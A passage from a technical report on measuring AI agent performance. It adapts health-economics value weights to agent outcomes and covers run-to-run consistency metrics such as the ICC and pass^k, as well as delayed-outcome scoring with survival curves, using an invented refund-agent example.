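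The switch changed the questionnaire as well as the values, so the test cannot show how much of the effect came from the values alone. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) isolated the effect of the values by scoring the same answers from 7,169 adults with both the new UK value set and a set for England published in 2018, which NICE had declined to use because of concerns about its data and modelling.

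| | UK set | England set |
|---|---|---|
| Average for all adults | 0.891 | 0.885 |
| Average for people who called their health very bad | 0.243 | 0.313 |
| Value of the worst possible profile | −0.567 | −0.285 |

The UK and England value sets give almost equal averages for all adults because only about 2% of people said their health was very bad. The choice of set matters much more for that group. Restoring someone with the group's average value to full health for a year gains 0.757 QALYs with the UK set and 0.687 with the England set, a difference of about 10%. The sets differ mainly in how much they deduct for severe pain. Cheng and colleagues point out that no outside measurement could show which set is right.

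With agents, too, two sets of value weights may give nearly identical scores to ordinary runs but different scores to the few very bad ones.

### Asking what an agent's outcomes are worth

One way to value a bad outcome is to ask what somebody would pay to avoid it. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, do this for large language models, the kind of AI model on which most current agents run. Their price of error is the most a user would pay to avoid a single mistake. They add similar prices for waiting and for getting no answer, which gives the total cost of one request:

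total cost = C + λ_L L + λ_E E + λ_A A

Here C is the cost of running the model and L is the waiting time. E is 1 if the model makes an error and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if it gives no answer and 0 otherwise. Each λ is the corresponding price. The formula separates a wrong answer from no answer, as the refund states do, but it gives all errors the same price. An evaluator who wants to distinguish a harmless error from a disastrous one needs a price for each outcome state.

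Estimating these prices can be difficult. Zellinger and Thomson work through the example of a wrong medical diagnosis. They assume that a malpractice lawsuit costs $500,000, that one diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit, that two-thirds of lawsuits follow a real error, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The price of an error is then:

$500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) ≈ $333

The stated price is about $1,000, but the figures behind it give $333. A larger problem is that the calculation counts only wrong diagnoses that lead to a lawsuit, which on these assumptions is one in 1,500, and leaves out the harm to the other 1,499 patients. It measures what errors cost the doctor or the insurer, which may be far less than the harm to patients.

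A rough estimate of what an error costs can still be enough for a decision. Reasoning models cost more because they work through a problem at length before answering. Zellinger and Thomson found that, on difficult mathematics questions, these models were the better choice once an error cost more than one cent. When they also priced waiting at $10 a minute, the threshold rose to $10. Someone unsure whether an error costs $100 or $1,000 does not need to find out if both figures are well above the threshold.

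The evaluator converts prices into value weights by dividing them by the price of a full completion. For example, if a company would pay $10 for a correct travel booking and $150 to have no booking instead of one for the wrong date, the wrong booking has a value weight of −150/10 = −15. The evaluator should word the pricing question the same way for every outcome, because people often demand more money to accept a loss than they would pay to prevent it.

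Evaluators can also leave money out and ask people to trade numbers of completed tasks. If a manager thinks that 100 refund cases with a small defect are as good as 80 full completions and 20 untouched cases, the value weight of a small defect is 0.8. If the manager thinks it would take 20 full completions to make up for one run that ends in a harmful state, the value weight v of that state satisfies v + 20 = 0, so v is −20.

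This resembles a time trade-off with extra healthy years, and it has the same limitation. If the manager can offer at most ten full completions in exchange, no answer can be lower than −10. The evaluator should keep raising the number of completions until the manager says that it is enough or that no number would be. If no number would be enough, the outcome needs a gate, because no value weight can represent that view.

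A standard gamble works too. The manager can leave a case untouched or give it to an agent that will resolve it fully with probability p and otherwise pay the wrong person. If the two options seem equally good, then:

p + (1 − p)v = 0, so v = −p / (1 − p)

A manager who needs a 95% chance of success gives the wrong payment a value weight of −19, and one who needs 98% gives it −49. Few people can reliably say which they would require, so it helps to ask the question in numbers of cases too and compare the answers.

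Rating scales are least suitable for very bad outcomes. Suppose the wrong payment is rated 0 and a full completion is rated 100. To give the wrong payment a value weight of −20, the manager would have to rate an untouched case at about 95. Many people would rate it much lower, which would make the wrong payment look far less serious than their other answers imply.

### Value weights for the refund agents

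Suppose the shop in the invented example assigns a value of 1 to a full resolution (A), 0.8 to a small defect (B), 0.4 to a case partly done and handed back (C), and 0 to nothing useful (D). At first, it also assigns 0 to a payment sent to the wrong person (E).

Agent P's 400 runs are then worth 240 + 60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.4 = 304 full completions, or 0.760 per run. Agent Q's are worth 280 + 58 × 0.8 + 32 × 0.4 = 339.2, or 0.848 per run, so Q looks clearly better.

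The shop then asks its manager to value state E, and the manager answers −20. Q's two wrong payments now subtract the value of 40 full completions from its total, leaving 299.2, or 0.748 per run. P never paid the wrong person, so it stays at 0.760 and moves ahead of Q.

Q's other runs are worth 35.2 full completions more than P's, and it made two wrong payments. The order therefore changes when each wrong payment costs 35.2 / 2 = 17.6 full completions:

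| Value weight of E | Agent P | Agent Q | Better on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.760 | 0.848 | Q |
| −10 | 0.760 | 0.798 | Q |
| −17.6 | 0.760 | 0.760 | Equal |
| −20 | 0.760 | 0.748 | P |

The weights of B and C have little effect on this choice. If b and c are those two weights, the flip point is −(20 − b − 4c). It ranges from −20, if the shop considers both outcomes worthless, to −15, if it considers both as good as a full resolution. The shop should therefore spend most of its effort on deciding how bad a wrong payment is.

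In a standard gamble, a value weight of −17.6 corresponds to needing a 94.6% chance of success. The lowest value in any of the EQ-5D sets for the UK and England is −0.594, far above this flip point. If the shop had followed health economists in allowing no value below −1, Q would have won however bad the manager considered wrong payments to be.

### Are the steps between values equal?

Averaging values makes sense only if equal differences between them are equally important, so that going from 0 to 0.4 matters as much as going from 0.6 to 1. People can assign a number to every outcome without their numbers having this property.

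Stroke researchers faced this problem when they assigned values to the levels of the Rankin Scale. The utility-weighted Rankin Scale gives levels 0 to 6 the weights 1, 0.91, 0.76, 0.65, 0.33, 0 and 0. Moving a patient from level 4 to level 3 adds 0.32, more than three times as much as moving one from level 1 to level 0. The DAWN trial, which tested removing blood clots 6 to 24 hours after a stroke, used this scale for one of its two main outcomes. With the weights multiplied by ten, patients who had the procedure averaged 5.5, compared with 3.4 in the control group.

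These weights improve on treating all the steps as equal, but critics object to several of them. Death and being bedridden with constant nursing care both have a weight of 0, so a treatment that kept patients alive but bedridden would get no credit for it. Some people think that condition is worse than death, while others would much rather live, and a weight of 0 fits neither view. The weights are also averages of results from time trade-off studies and from studies in which clinicians traded off numbers of patients, so it is unclear exactly what a difference of 0.1 represents.

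The refund shop can test its scale with a question it didn't use to set the weights. The weights of 0.8 and 0.4 imply that one case with a small defect is as good as two that are partly done. If the manager thinks it is as good as four, at least one of the weights is wrong.

The value of one run may also depend on what happened in the others. A shop might absorb two wrong payments a year, but 50 might lead its payment company to close the account. The fiftieth wrong payment would then be much worse than the first, and a single weight could not describe both. Asking the manager to value whole batches of runs, such as 10,000 cases with 50 wrong payments, would be better.

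### Do the values add up across people?

Adding up QALYs means assuming that a gain of 0.1 for each of ten people is as good as a gain of 1 for one person. Time trade-off questions are only about the respondent's own life, so the answers provide no direct evidence for this assumption. Cheng and colleagues note that critics have questioned whether such answers can support comparisons between people at all.

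People's stated priorities can also depend on the question they are asked. The Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, points out in *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* that a value set comes from people thinking about their own health. When researchers ask instead how a health service should treat people near the end of life, many people prefer better quality of life to longer life. The new UK value set, though also based on the public's answers, tends to favour longer life.

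An agent's work can affect several people. If it pays the wrong customer, the shop loses money, the right customer has to wait, and an employee has to sort out the mistake. A value weight based only on the shop's willingness to pay leaves out harm to the others that costs the shop nothing. Stainer and colleagues valued the lives of carers separately from those of patients and found that the carers' values also fell as the disease became more severe, from 0.85 to 0.64. The shop could likewise value outcomes separately for customers and employees, and report each group's values before deciding how to combine them.

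### Whose values should count?

People with a health problem often rate it as less bad than the general public does, because the public struggles to imagine how people adapt. The difference depends on the problem. Devlin and colleagues describe research in which patients were less troubled than the public by problems with mobility and self-care, but more troubled by pain and anxiety. Most health agencies use the public's values, on the grounds that taxpayers fund the service and may all need it one day. Sweden's agency prefers patients' values.

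Values also differ between countries. In *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria*, the worst health profile has a value of −0.733, compared with −0.567 in the UK. People within a country disagree too, and a national value is an average across them. Schneider (2024), in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, used an online survey to build a separate value set for each of 874 people. This suggests that an organisation could do the same for a handful of managers, employees and customers.

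Devlin and colleagues conclude that no set of values is neutral. They advise researchers to justify their choice, ideally before analysing the data, and to check whether another set would change the result. For the refund agents, the shop can publish the flip point along with the scores. A reader who thinks a wrong payment cancels out ten full completions should prefer Q, and one who thinks it cancels out thirty should prefer P.

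## Measuring how much results vary from run to run

In the invented example, agent P fully resolved 60% of its refund runs. That average does not show whether the agent resolves the same 60% of cases every time or has a 60% chance of resolving each one. To find out, the shop has to measure the agent's consistency, which is how similar its results are when it repeats a task.

### Repeating each task

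The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the agent's model, instructions, tools and limits, and choose the tasks.
2. Run every task several times, restoring the test environment before each run. A refund that one run has paid must not still be in the ledger when the next run starts.
3. Calculate each task's average score and how far its runs spread around that average.
4. Report the differences between tasks and the differences between runs separately, next to the overall average.

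Five runs per task is a common choice. Starting them at different times is better than starting them all at once, because runs that are affected by the same server fault will look more alike than they should.

### Splitting the variance

Variance is the average squared distance of a set of scores from their mean. When an agent has repeated every task, the variance of its scores has two parts. The between-task variance, σ_b², reflects the fact that some tasks are harder for the agent than others. The within-task variance, σ_w², reflects differences between runs of the same task. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share that comes from differences between tasks:

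ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

An ICC of 1 means every run of a task gets the same score. An ICC near 0 means scores vary almost as much within a task as across the whole benchmark, so a single run shows very little about which tasks the agent can do.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports on an agent, built on a Sonnet model, that attempted each of 87 tasks five times. The variance in its scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within tasks, so the ICC was 0.143 / 0.183 = 0.78. The other 22% of the variance came from differences between runs of the same task. The agent passed 19.3% of individual runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed all five runs on about 0.03% of tasks, but it did so on 13.8%. Its results still varied from run to run, since it passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time.

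The variation was also concentrated in a few tasks. The median task had a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.007 across its runs, while the tasks whose results did change averaged 0.350. *Putting the individual into reliability*, a psychology paper, argues that researchers should check whether variation within a person is similar for everyone before they summarise it in one figure. Evaluators of agents should likewise list the tasks whose results vary most, since those are the ones to fix or to give to an employee.

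### When a higher ICC does not mean a steadier agent

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, proposed the ICC as a standard measure for agents. They advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also improves. But the ICC can rise either because the agent has become steadier or because the tasks differ more in difficulty.

Suppose an agent has a within-task variance of 0.04. On a set of similar tasks with a between-task variance of 0.04, its ICC is 0.5. On a more varied set with a between-task variance of 0.16, its ICC is 0.8, even though the agent's results vary just as much from run to run. Medical researchers know this effect well. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* warns that the same measurement error looks more important when the patients are alike. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates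 in the human brain* notes that researchers can raise the ICC of a brain scan just by recruiting people whose ages differ more.

A change of agent can have the same effect, because a more capable agent may spread the tasks out by solving some and still failing others. Mustahsan and colleagues ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants with three levels of difficulty. They published the between-task variance and the ICC, from which the within-task variance in the last column follows:

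| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Within-task variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.078 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.054 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.061 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.064 |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.044 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.094 |

GPT-5 had the higher ICC at every level, but it was clearly more consistent from run to run only at level 1. At level 3, both its ICC and its within-task variance were twice GPT-4o's. Mustahsan and colleagues took the higher ICC at level 3 as a sign that the improvement was genuine. GPT-5 was more capable there, but its results on a given question varied more, largely because GPT-4o almost always failed. Reporting the within-task variance itself, as Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend, avoids this mistake.

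Too few runs can also inflate the ICC. With T runs per task, the variance of the task averages includes σ_w²/T of run-to-run noise, which the evaluator should subtract to estimate σ_b². Without this correction, GPT-4o's ICC at level 3 was 0.428 with two runs per question and 0.304 with 64.

### Rabanser and colleagues' four dimensions of reliability

The most extensive attempt to measure agents' dependability is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They surveyed fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where a failure can be catastrophic, and drew from them four dimensions of reliability with twelve metrics:

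| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all pass or all fail |
| | Action types | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Action order | Whether runs take actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady cost, time and similar quantities are |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool names change, relative to normal |
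| | Prompt | Accuracy when the instructions are reworded, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether runs with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| | Brier score | How close confidence is to the actual result, which combines the other two |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks with no broken rule |
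| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they occur |

Each metric runs from 0 to 1. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with safety reported separately.

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that passed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all or none pass, 0.36 if four or one pass, and 0.04 if three or two pass. An earlier preprint used an incorrect formula that gave zero to every task with both passes and failures, so its outcome-consistency scores are not comparable with the corrected ones. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the error.

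Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench tasks that simulate an airline's customer service desk. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them. They ran each agent five times on each task and, where the provider allowed it, set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Results still varied because tiny rounding differences that depend on how busy a server is can change a model's output. They also reworded each task in five ways, altered data formats, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing.

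Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The dimensions also moved differently:

- Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.
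- Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA.
- Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate. On GAIA, they were no better at telling which of their own runs had failed.

The metrics themselves may explain part of the slow improvement. Robustness scores on the tracker already range from 0.84 to 0.99, so a third of the overall score had little room to rise. Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy. An agent with an average pass rate of 90% cannot score below (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, while one with an average of 50% can score anything from 0 to 1. On the tracker, the least accurate agent (16.7%) has an outcome consistency of 0.80, and an agent with 50.3% accuracy has 0.55. A model that goes from failing almost every task to solving half of them can therefore score lower on consistency,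 even though the newer version is preferable.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several other limitations. They used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and tested each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. The AI judge that assessed safety may have made mistakes. Other researchers could reasonably choose different metrics or weights. Setting the temperature to zero may overstate how reliable agents are at the settings that give the best accuracy. Consistency isn't always desirable, since someone who uses an agent for brainstorming wants different ideas each time. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that capability alone guarantees reliability only at perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks.

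Some newer agents are very steady on particular kinds of work. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran each of 50 computer-use tasks five times with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With the standard interface, 42 tasks received full credit every time, two received it four times out of five, and six never did. That gives an outcome consistency of 0.97, far above the minimum possible for an agent with that pass rate, 0.55. This result covers only one agent on one set of tasks, and is weak evidence of how steady the agent would be on open-ended work.

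### Consistency for graded scores

Rabanser and colleagues' outcome measure assumes that each run either passes or fails. The graded version below is new to this report.

For passes and fails, scored 1 and 0, the variance of a task's runs is p(1 − p). Multiplying out the original measure gives:

(2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = 1 − 4 × variance

The last expression does not require passes and fails. For K runs of a task with scores x₁ to x_K between 0 and 1, and a mean of x̄, the graded measure is:

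consistency = 1 − 4 × (1/K) Σ (x_k − x̄)²

When every score is 0 or 1, the graded measure is the same as the original. The variance of scores between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, reached when half are 0 and half are 1, so the graded measure also runs from 0 to 1.

Two hypothetical agents, S and V, each attempt the same task five times. S scores 0.7 every time. V scores 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. Both have a mean of 0.7. S has no variance, so its consistency is 1. V's squared distances from the mean are 0.09, 0.09, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.49, which average 0.16, so its consistency is 1 − 4 × 0.16 = 0.36.

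An agent that scores 0 every time also has a consistency of 1, so a buyer who chose by consistency alone might pick an agent that never accomplishes anything. Consistency is useful only alongside the agent's average score, or level.

Measured consistency also depends on the number of runs. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each task has a true consistency of 0, but with five runs per task its measured consistency will average 0.2, because the variance among five runs is on average four-fifths of the true variance. A fair comparison needs the same number of runs for each agent.

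Negative value weights need separate treatment. If a refund agent fully resolves four runs but pays the wrong person in the fifth, and that error has a value weight of −20, the formula gives a consistency of −281. Dividing the variance by the square of the new range, 21², brings the result back between 0 and 1, but V's consistency would then be above 0.998 and almost indistinguishable from S's. Entering harmful runs as 0 in this calculation and reporting how many there were is better.

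### Clearing a chosen bar every time

Whether S or V is more dependable depends on how good a result has to be. If the user needs a score of at least 0.6, S succeeds every time and V succeeds three times in five. If the user needs at least 0.9, S never succeeds and V still succeeds three times in five.

The evaluator can therefore choose a bar and estimate pass^k, the probability that k runs all clear it. An unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs, drawn from the task's recorded runs, in which every run clears the bar. Three of V's five runs clear either bar. Only one of the ten possible groups of three runs contains all three successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 1/10.

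| Agent | Mean score | Consistency | pass^3 at 0.6 | pass^3 at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.7 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| V | 0.7 | 0.36 | 10% | 10% |
| Always scores 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

The bar should depend on the job. If an employee finishes every case anyway, 0.6 may be enough. If the agent's work goes straight to the customer, the shop may need 0.9 or more, and S, though perfectly consistent, would be useless to it. Publishing the figures at several bars lets readers choose the one that fits their needs.

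### Repeated runs on ExpertCrowd-SWE

On the programming benchmark ExpertCrowd-SWE, Vrdoljak and colleagues found a real pair of agents that resemble V and S. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have average scores too close to separate, but they differ in steadiness:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 67.3% | 63.7% |
| Average of the best run in five | 80.9% | 71.4% |
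| Average standard deviation within a task | 13.6 points | 7.3 points |
| Tasks with full credit at least once in five runs | 47 | 36 |
| Tasks with full credit on all five runs | 9 | 15 |

Claude Opus 5.5 found a complete solution to more tasks, so it would be the better choice for someone who can run an agent several times and check the results, while someone who has to rely on a single attempt may prefer GPT-6 Astra. The graded consistency measure would be roughly 0.93 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.98 for GPT-6 Astra. That difference looks small, so the standard deviation in points is easier to interpret here.

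Vrdoljak and colleagues also compared two sources of uncertainty in the overall scores. Across the seven models, the 95% margin from rerunning the same 100 tasks was between 0.4 and 1.9 points. The margin from having chosen these 100 tasks and not others was between 3.3 and 5.5 points. The formula for the variance of a benchmark average, with n tasks and T runs of each, explains the difference:

variance of the average = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

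More runs per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance and the evaluator can do 400 runs in total. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. Measuring consistency, however, requires more runs per task. The ICC stabilized after 8 to 16 runs per question on easier GAIA questions and after about 32 on the hardest. An evaluator with a limited budget could run many tasks a few times each and repeat a smaller sample of them much more often.

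An agent's overall benchmark score can therefore be stable even when its results on individual tasks vary widely. Claude Fable 5.1 had the largest spread within tasks, 16.9 points, but the smallest rerun margin, 0.4 points, because its good and bad runs cancelled out over 100 tasks. The margin was probably this small partly by luck, since a spread that large would normally give a margin of about 1.5 points. Other benchmarks have the same pattern. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), agents' overall scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.9 points between rounds, while the same agent's result on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 coding scenarios. Its overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, but half of the scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others.

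Results also vary with the choice of benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) attributes about 33% of the variance in a set of agent results to differences between tasks within a benchmark and 26% to differences between benchmarks. A shop choosing a refund agent will usually improve its estimate of the agent's average performance more by testing on a broad sample of its own cases than by rerunning someone else's benchmark.

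### Failed attempts and weak results

A low average can mean that an agent often does mediocre work, or that it does good work but sometimes gets nowhere. A two-part split separates them. The evaluator records whether each run made a real attempt, and then scores only the runs that did. If a is the share of real attempts and m their average score, and all other runs score 0, then:

average score = a × m

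variance = a × v + a(1 − a) × m²

Here v is the variance among the real attempts. If V's run with a score of 0 was not a real attempt, then a is 0.8, m is 0.875 and the average is 0.7, as before. The variance among the four real attempts is about 0.047, so the first term of the variance is 0.0375 and the second is 0.1225. About three-quarters of V's variance therefore comes from the run that scored 0. V's developers should find out why that run failed before they try to improve the others.

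Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, used this kind of split on four scientific tasks, such as using images to estimate how far away galaxies are. They varied the agent's information, reasoning, checking instructions, time limit and model, and ran each of the resulting 432 configurations per task five times. A run counted as a real attempt if its score beat that of a trivial answer by a set margin. On the galaxy task, 53.8% of completed runs failed that test, compared with 0.5% on a DNA sequence classification task.

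In the three tasks where a specialist model could help the agent, about 54% of the variance among real attempts came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. Including the failed attempts raised this to about 61%, because a few extremely low scores add a lot of variance. On the galaxy task, every completed run with a complete recipe made a real attempt, while about nine in ten runs without any extra information did not.

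The test for a real attempt is based on the score, so an agent that tries hard and does badly fails it. Wiedmann and colleagues also warn that selecting runs by their results can bias the variance, and they report the figures both ways. Runs that never finish need a separate count. In the main experiments, 19.3% of runs timed out and received no score.

Leaving out runs that hit the step or output limit can make an agent look more consistent than it is. Vrdoljak and colleagues replaced such runs, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is reasonable for measuring the quality of finished work, but a shop still has an unresolved case when its agent reaches a limit. The shop should report the share of runs that finish, the share of finished runs that make a real attempt, and the average score of those attempts.

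### Whether the risk of failure rises during a task

Repeated runs can also help show whether an agent becomes more likely to fail as a long task goes on, which affects when an employee should check its work. METR's time-horizon curve plots an agent's success rate against the time a human needs for the task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a model with a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. Under that model, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. Later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on.

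Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curve cannot support that conclusion, because it mixes tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent's chance of success halves with every hour of length on half of the tasks, and with every four hours on the rest. Its risk of failure is constant within each task, and it succeeds on 28% of four-hour tasks. If the same constant risk applied to every task, it would succeed on 8% of eight-hour tasks. It actually succeeds on 13%, because nearly all of its successes at that length are on the easier kind, so the risk appears to fall. In Zhao's model, if the steepness β of METR's curve is below 1, a falling, constant or rising risk within tasks can produce exactly the same curve.

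Running each task twice helps show whether the risk of failure is constant or rises during a task. If the risk is constant, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task does (48% of the time in the example). If the risk rises, the two one-hour runs both succeed more often than the two-hour run does.

When Zhao applied this idea to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling risk. In the older of two data releases, all five of the most capable models showed signs of a rising risk. The newer release was less clear, and the signs disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The test assumes that runs are independent, that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, and that a long task is like a short one continued. The data would look the same if difficulty grew faster than the time a human needs. To tell these explanations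 apart, researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs at each length.

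## Scoring results that take time to show

Evaluators usually grade a run as soon as it ends, but some faults appear only later. A refund case that looks resolved on Monday may come back on Friday because the customer disputes the amount. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, use the term "temporal collapse" for mistaking short-term success for a lasting result. They found it in several of the 28 AI deployments they examined. In education, for example, AI systems often helped students complete tasks without improving what they remembered later.

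An evaluator can guard against it in five steps:

1. Name the final outcome that matters.
2. Choose a follow-up window, the length of time for which to watch each case.
3. If that is too long to wait, pick an early measure to stand in for the final outcome.
4. Check that the stand-in predicts the final outcome.
5. Treat cases with unfinished follow-up as unknown, and not as successes.

### The final outcome and the follow-up window

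For the refund shop, the final outcome might be that the right customer has the right amount, the records are correct and nobody has had to reopen the case. A 30-day window starting when the agent closes the case gives most customers time to check their bank statements, but it misses errors found only when the accountant closes the quarter. To choose a window, the shop could check in a sample of old cases how long it took for reopenings to become rare.

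The length of the observation window can change the result. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines of code that AI agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects. It tracked when lines were first changed or deleted after a project merged them into its main version. In the first 14 days, this happened to agent and human lines at almost the same rate, but after 90 days the rate for agent lines was 35% lower. By the end of 2025, 28.0% of agent lines and 34.5% of human lines had been changed or deleted.

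Those figures give every contribution equal weight, regardless of size. If every line counts equally instead, the difference is no longer statistically significant, because a few huge contributions dominate. In an example from Rahman and colleagues, one contribution adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each, which nobody touches. Then 91% of the lines have changed, but only 1% of the contributions. The shop faces the same choice if one business customer accounts for hundreds of its refunds.

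*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed the same code under 88 combinations of measurement choices. For Devin, an agent that works with little supervision, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed its code changing sooner than human code. Only 3 still did after the analysis accounted for how lines in the same project tend to change together. Reopened refunds can cluster in the same way. If an agent misreads one clause of the returns policy, 20 customers may complain about the same fault.

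Rahman and colleagues note that earlier studies of agent code used observation windows from three days to about a year. A longer window catches more faults, but if the study has a fixed end date, it also leaves out the newest contributions, so it changes which code is studied as well as how long that code is followed.

Survival is also an imperfect sign of quality. People change good code to add features, and bad code can stay untouched because nobody has found the defect. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the changes to agent code and 32.5% of those to human code, which is too small a gap to suggest that agent code had many more hidden defects. A reopened refund is a clearer sign that something went wrong, but counting reopened cases misses customers who give up and shop elsewhere.

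### Censoring and survival curves

Some cases will not have reached the end of the window when an evaluator analyses the results. Statisticians call these cases right-censored. For example, if a case the shop closed 30 days ago has been sound so far, the shop doesn't yet know whether it will still be sound after 90 days.

A survival curve shows the share of cases still sound at each point in time. The usual way to estimate it, the Kaplan-Meier method, uses each case for as long as the evaluator has followed it. The formula is:

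S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … up to time t

Here n is the number of cases still sound and under observation at the start of a period, and d is the number that fail during it.

In the invented refund example, the shop has followed all the fully resolved cases for 30 days. Only half of the cases still sound at that point have the full 90 days of follow-up, because the agents closed the others too recently.

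| Days since closing | P: cases followed | P: reopened | P: still sound at end | Q: cases followed | Q: reopened | Q: still sound at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 240 | 6 | 97.5% | 280 | 7 | 97.5% |
| 8 to 30 | 234 | 6 | 95% | 273 | 21 | 90% |
| 31 to 90 | 114 | 3 | 92.5% | 126 | 7 | 85% |

Q's last figure is 0.90 × (1 − 7/126) = 0.85. The two agents look identical after a week, but by day 30 customers have reopened twice as large a share of Q's cases as of the other agent's.

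If the shop counts Q's 126 unfinished cases as sound, Q's 90-day figure comes out too high, at 245 out of 280, or 87.5%. If the shop leaves them out, the figure comes out too low, at 119 out of 154, or 77%, because this removes only cases that were going well and keeps every early failure.

The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that the censored cases will turn out like the ones the shop has followed for longer. That may be false if the newer cases come from the Christmas rush, or if the developers have updated the agent since the older cases. The shop should also run both agents over the same period. In the first study by Rahman and colleagues, Devin's code changed about as soon as human code over the whole period, but among contributions merged after mid-May 2025, it changed later. The apparent difference between Devin and the more closely supervised agents may therefore be partly due to when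 projects merged each agent's code.

### Rescoring the reopened refund cases

The shop uses 30 days as its window for scoring. In that time, customers reopen 12 of P's 240 full resolutions and 28 of Q's 280. An employee has to finish each of these cases, so they move from state A (fully resolved) to state C (partly done and handed back), and their value weight falls from 1 to 0.4. If payments to the wrong person (state E) still have a value of 0, the new averages are:

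P: (228 + 60 × 0.8 + 52 × 0.4) / 400 = 0.742

Q: (252 + 58 × 0.8 + 60 × 0.4) / 400 = 0.806

Before follow-up, the averages were 0.760 and 0.848. Q's lead has shrunk from 0.088 to 0.064.

The follow-up also lowered the flip point, from 17.6 full completions per wrong payment to 12.8. Q's cases, leaving aside its two wrong payments, are now worth 25.6 full completions more than P's, so P has the higher average if each wrong payment cancels out more than 12.8 full completions. A manager who thinks a wrong payment cancels out 15 would have chosen Q on the day the runs ended and would choose P a month later.

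Reopened cases also take employees' time, which affects the cost comparison. If follow-up shows that a payment went to the wrong person, the shop should move that case to state E, regardless of its first grade.

### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

In medical research, a surrogate endpoint is an early measure that stands in for the final outcome. Blood pressure, for example, can stand in for strokes that might not happen for many years. Using a surrogate saves time, but it can lead to the wrong conclusion about the final outcome.

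In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them to try to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient, then selected those whose extra beats fell sharply and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

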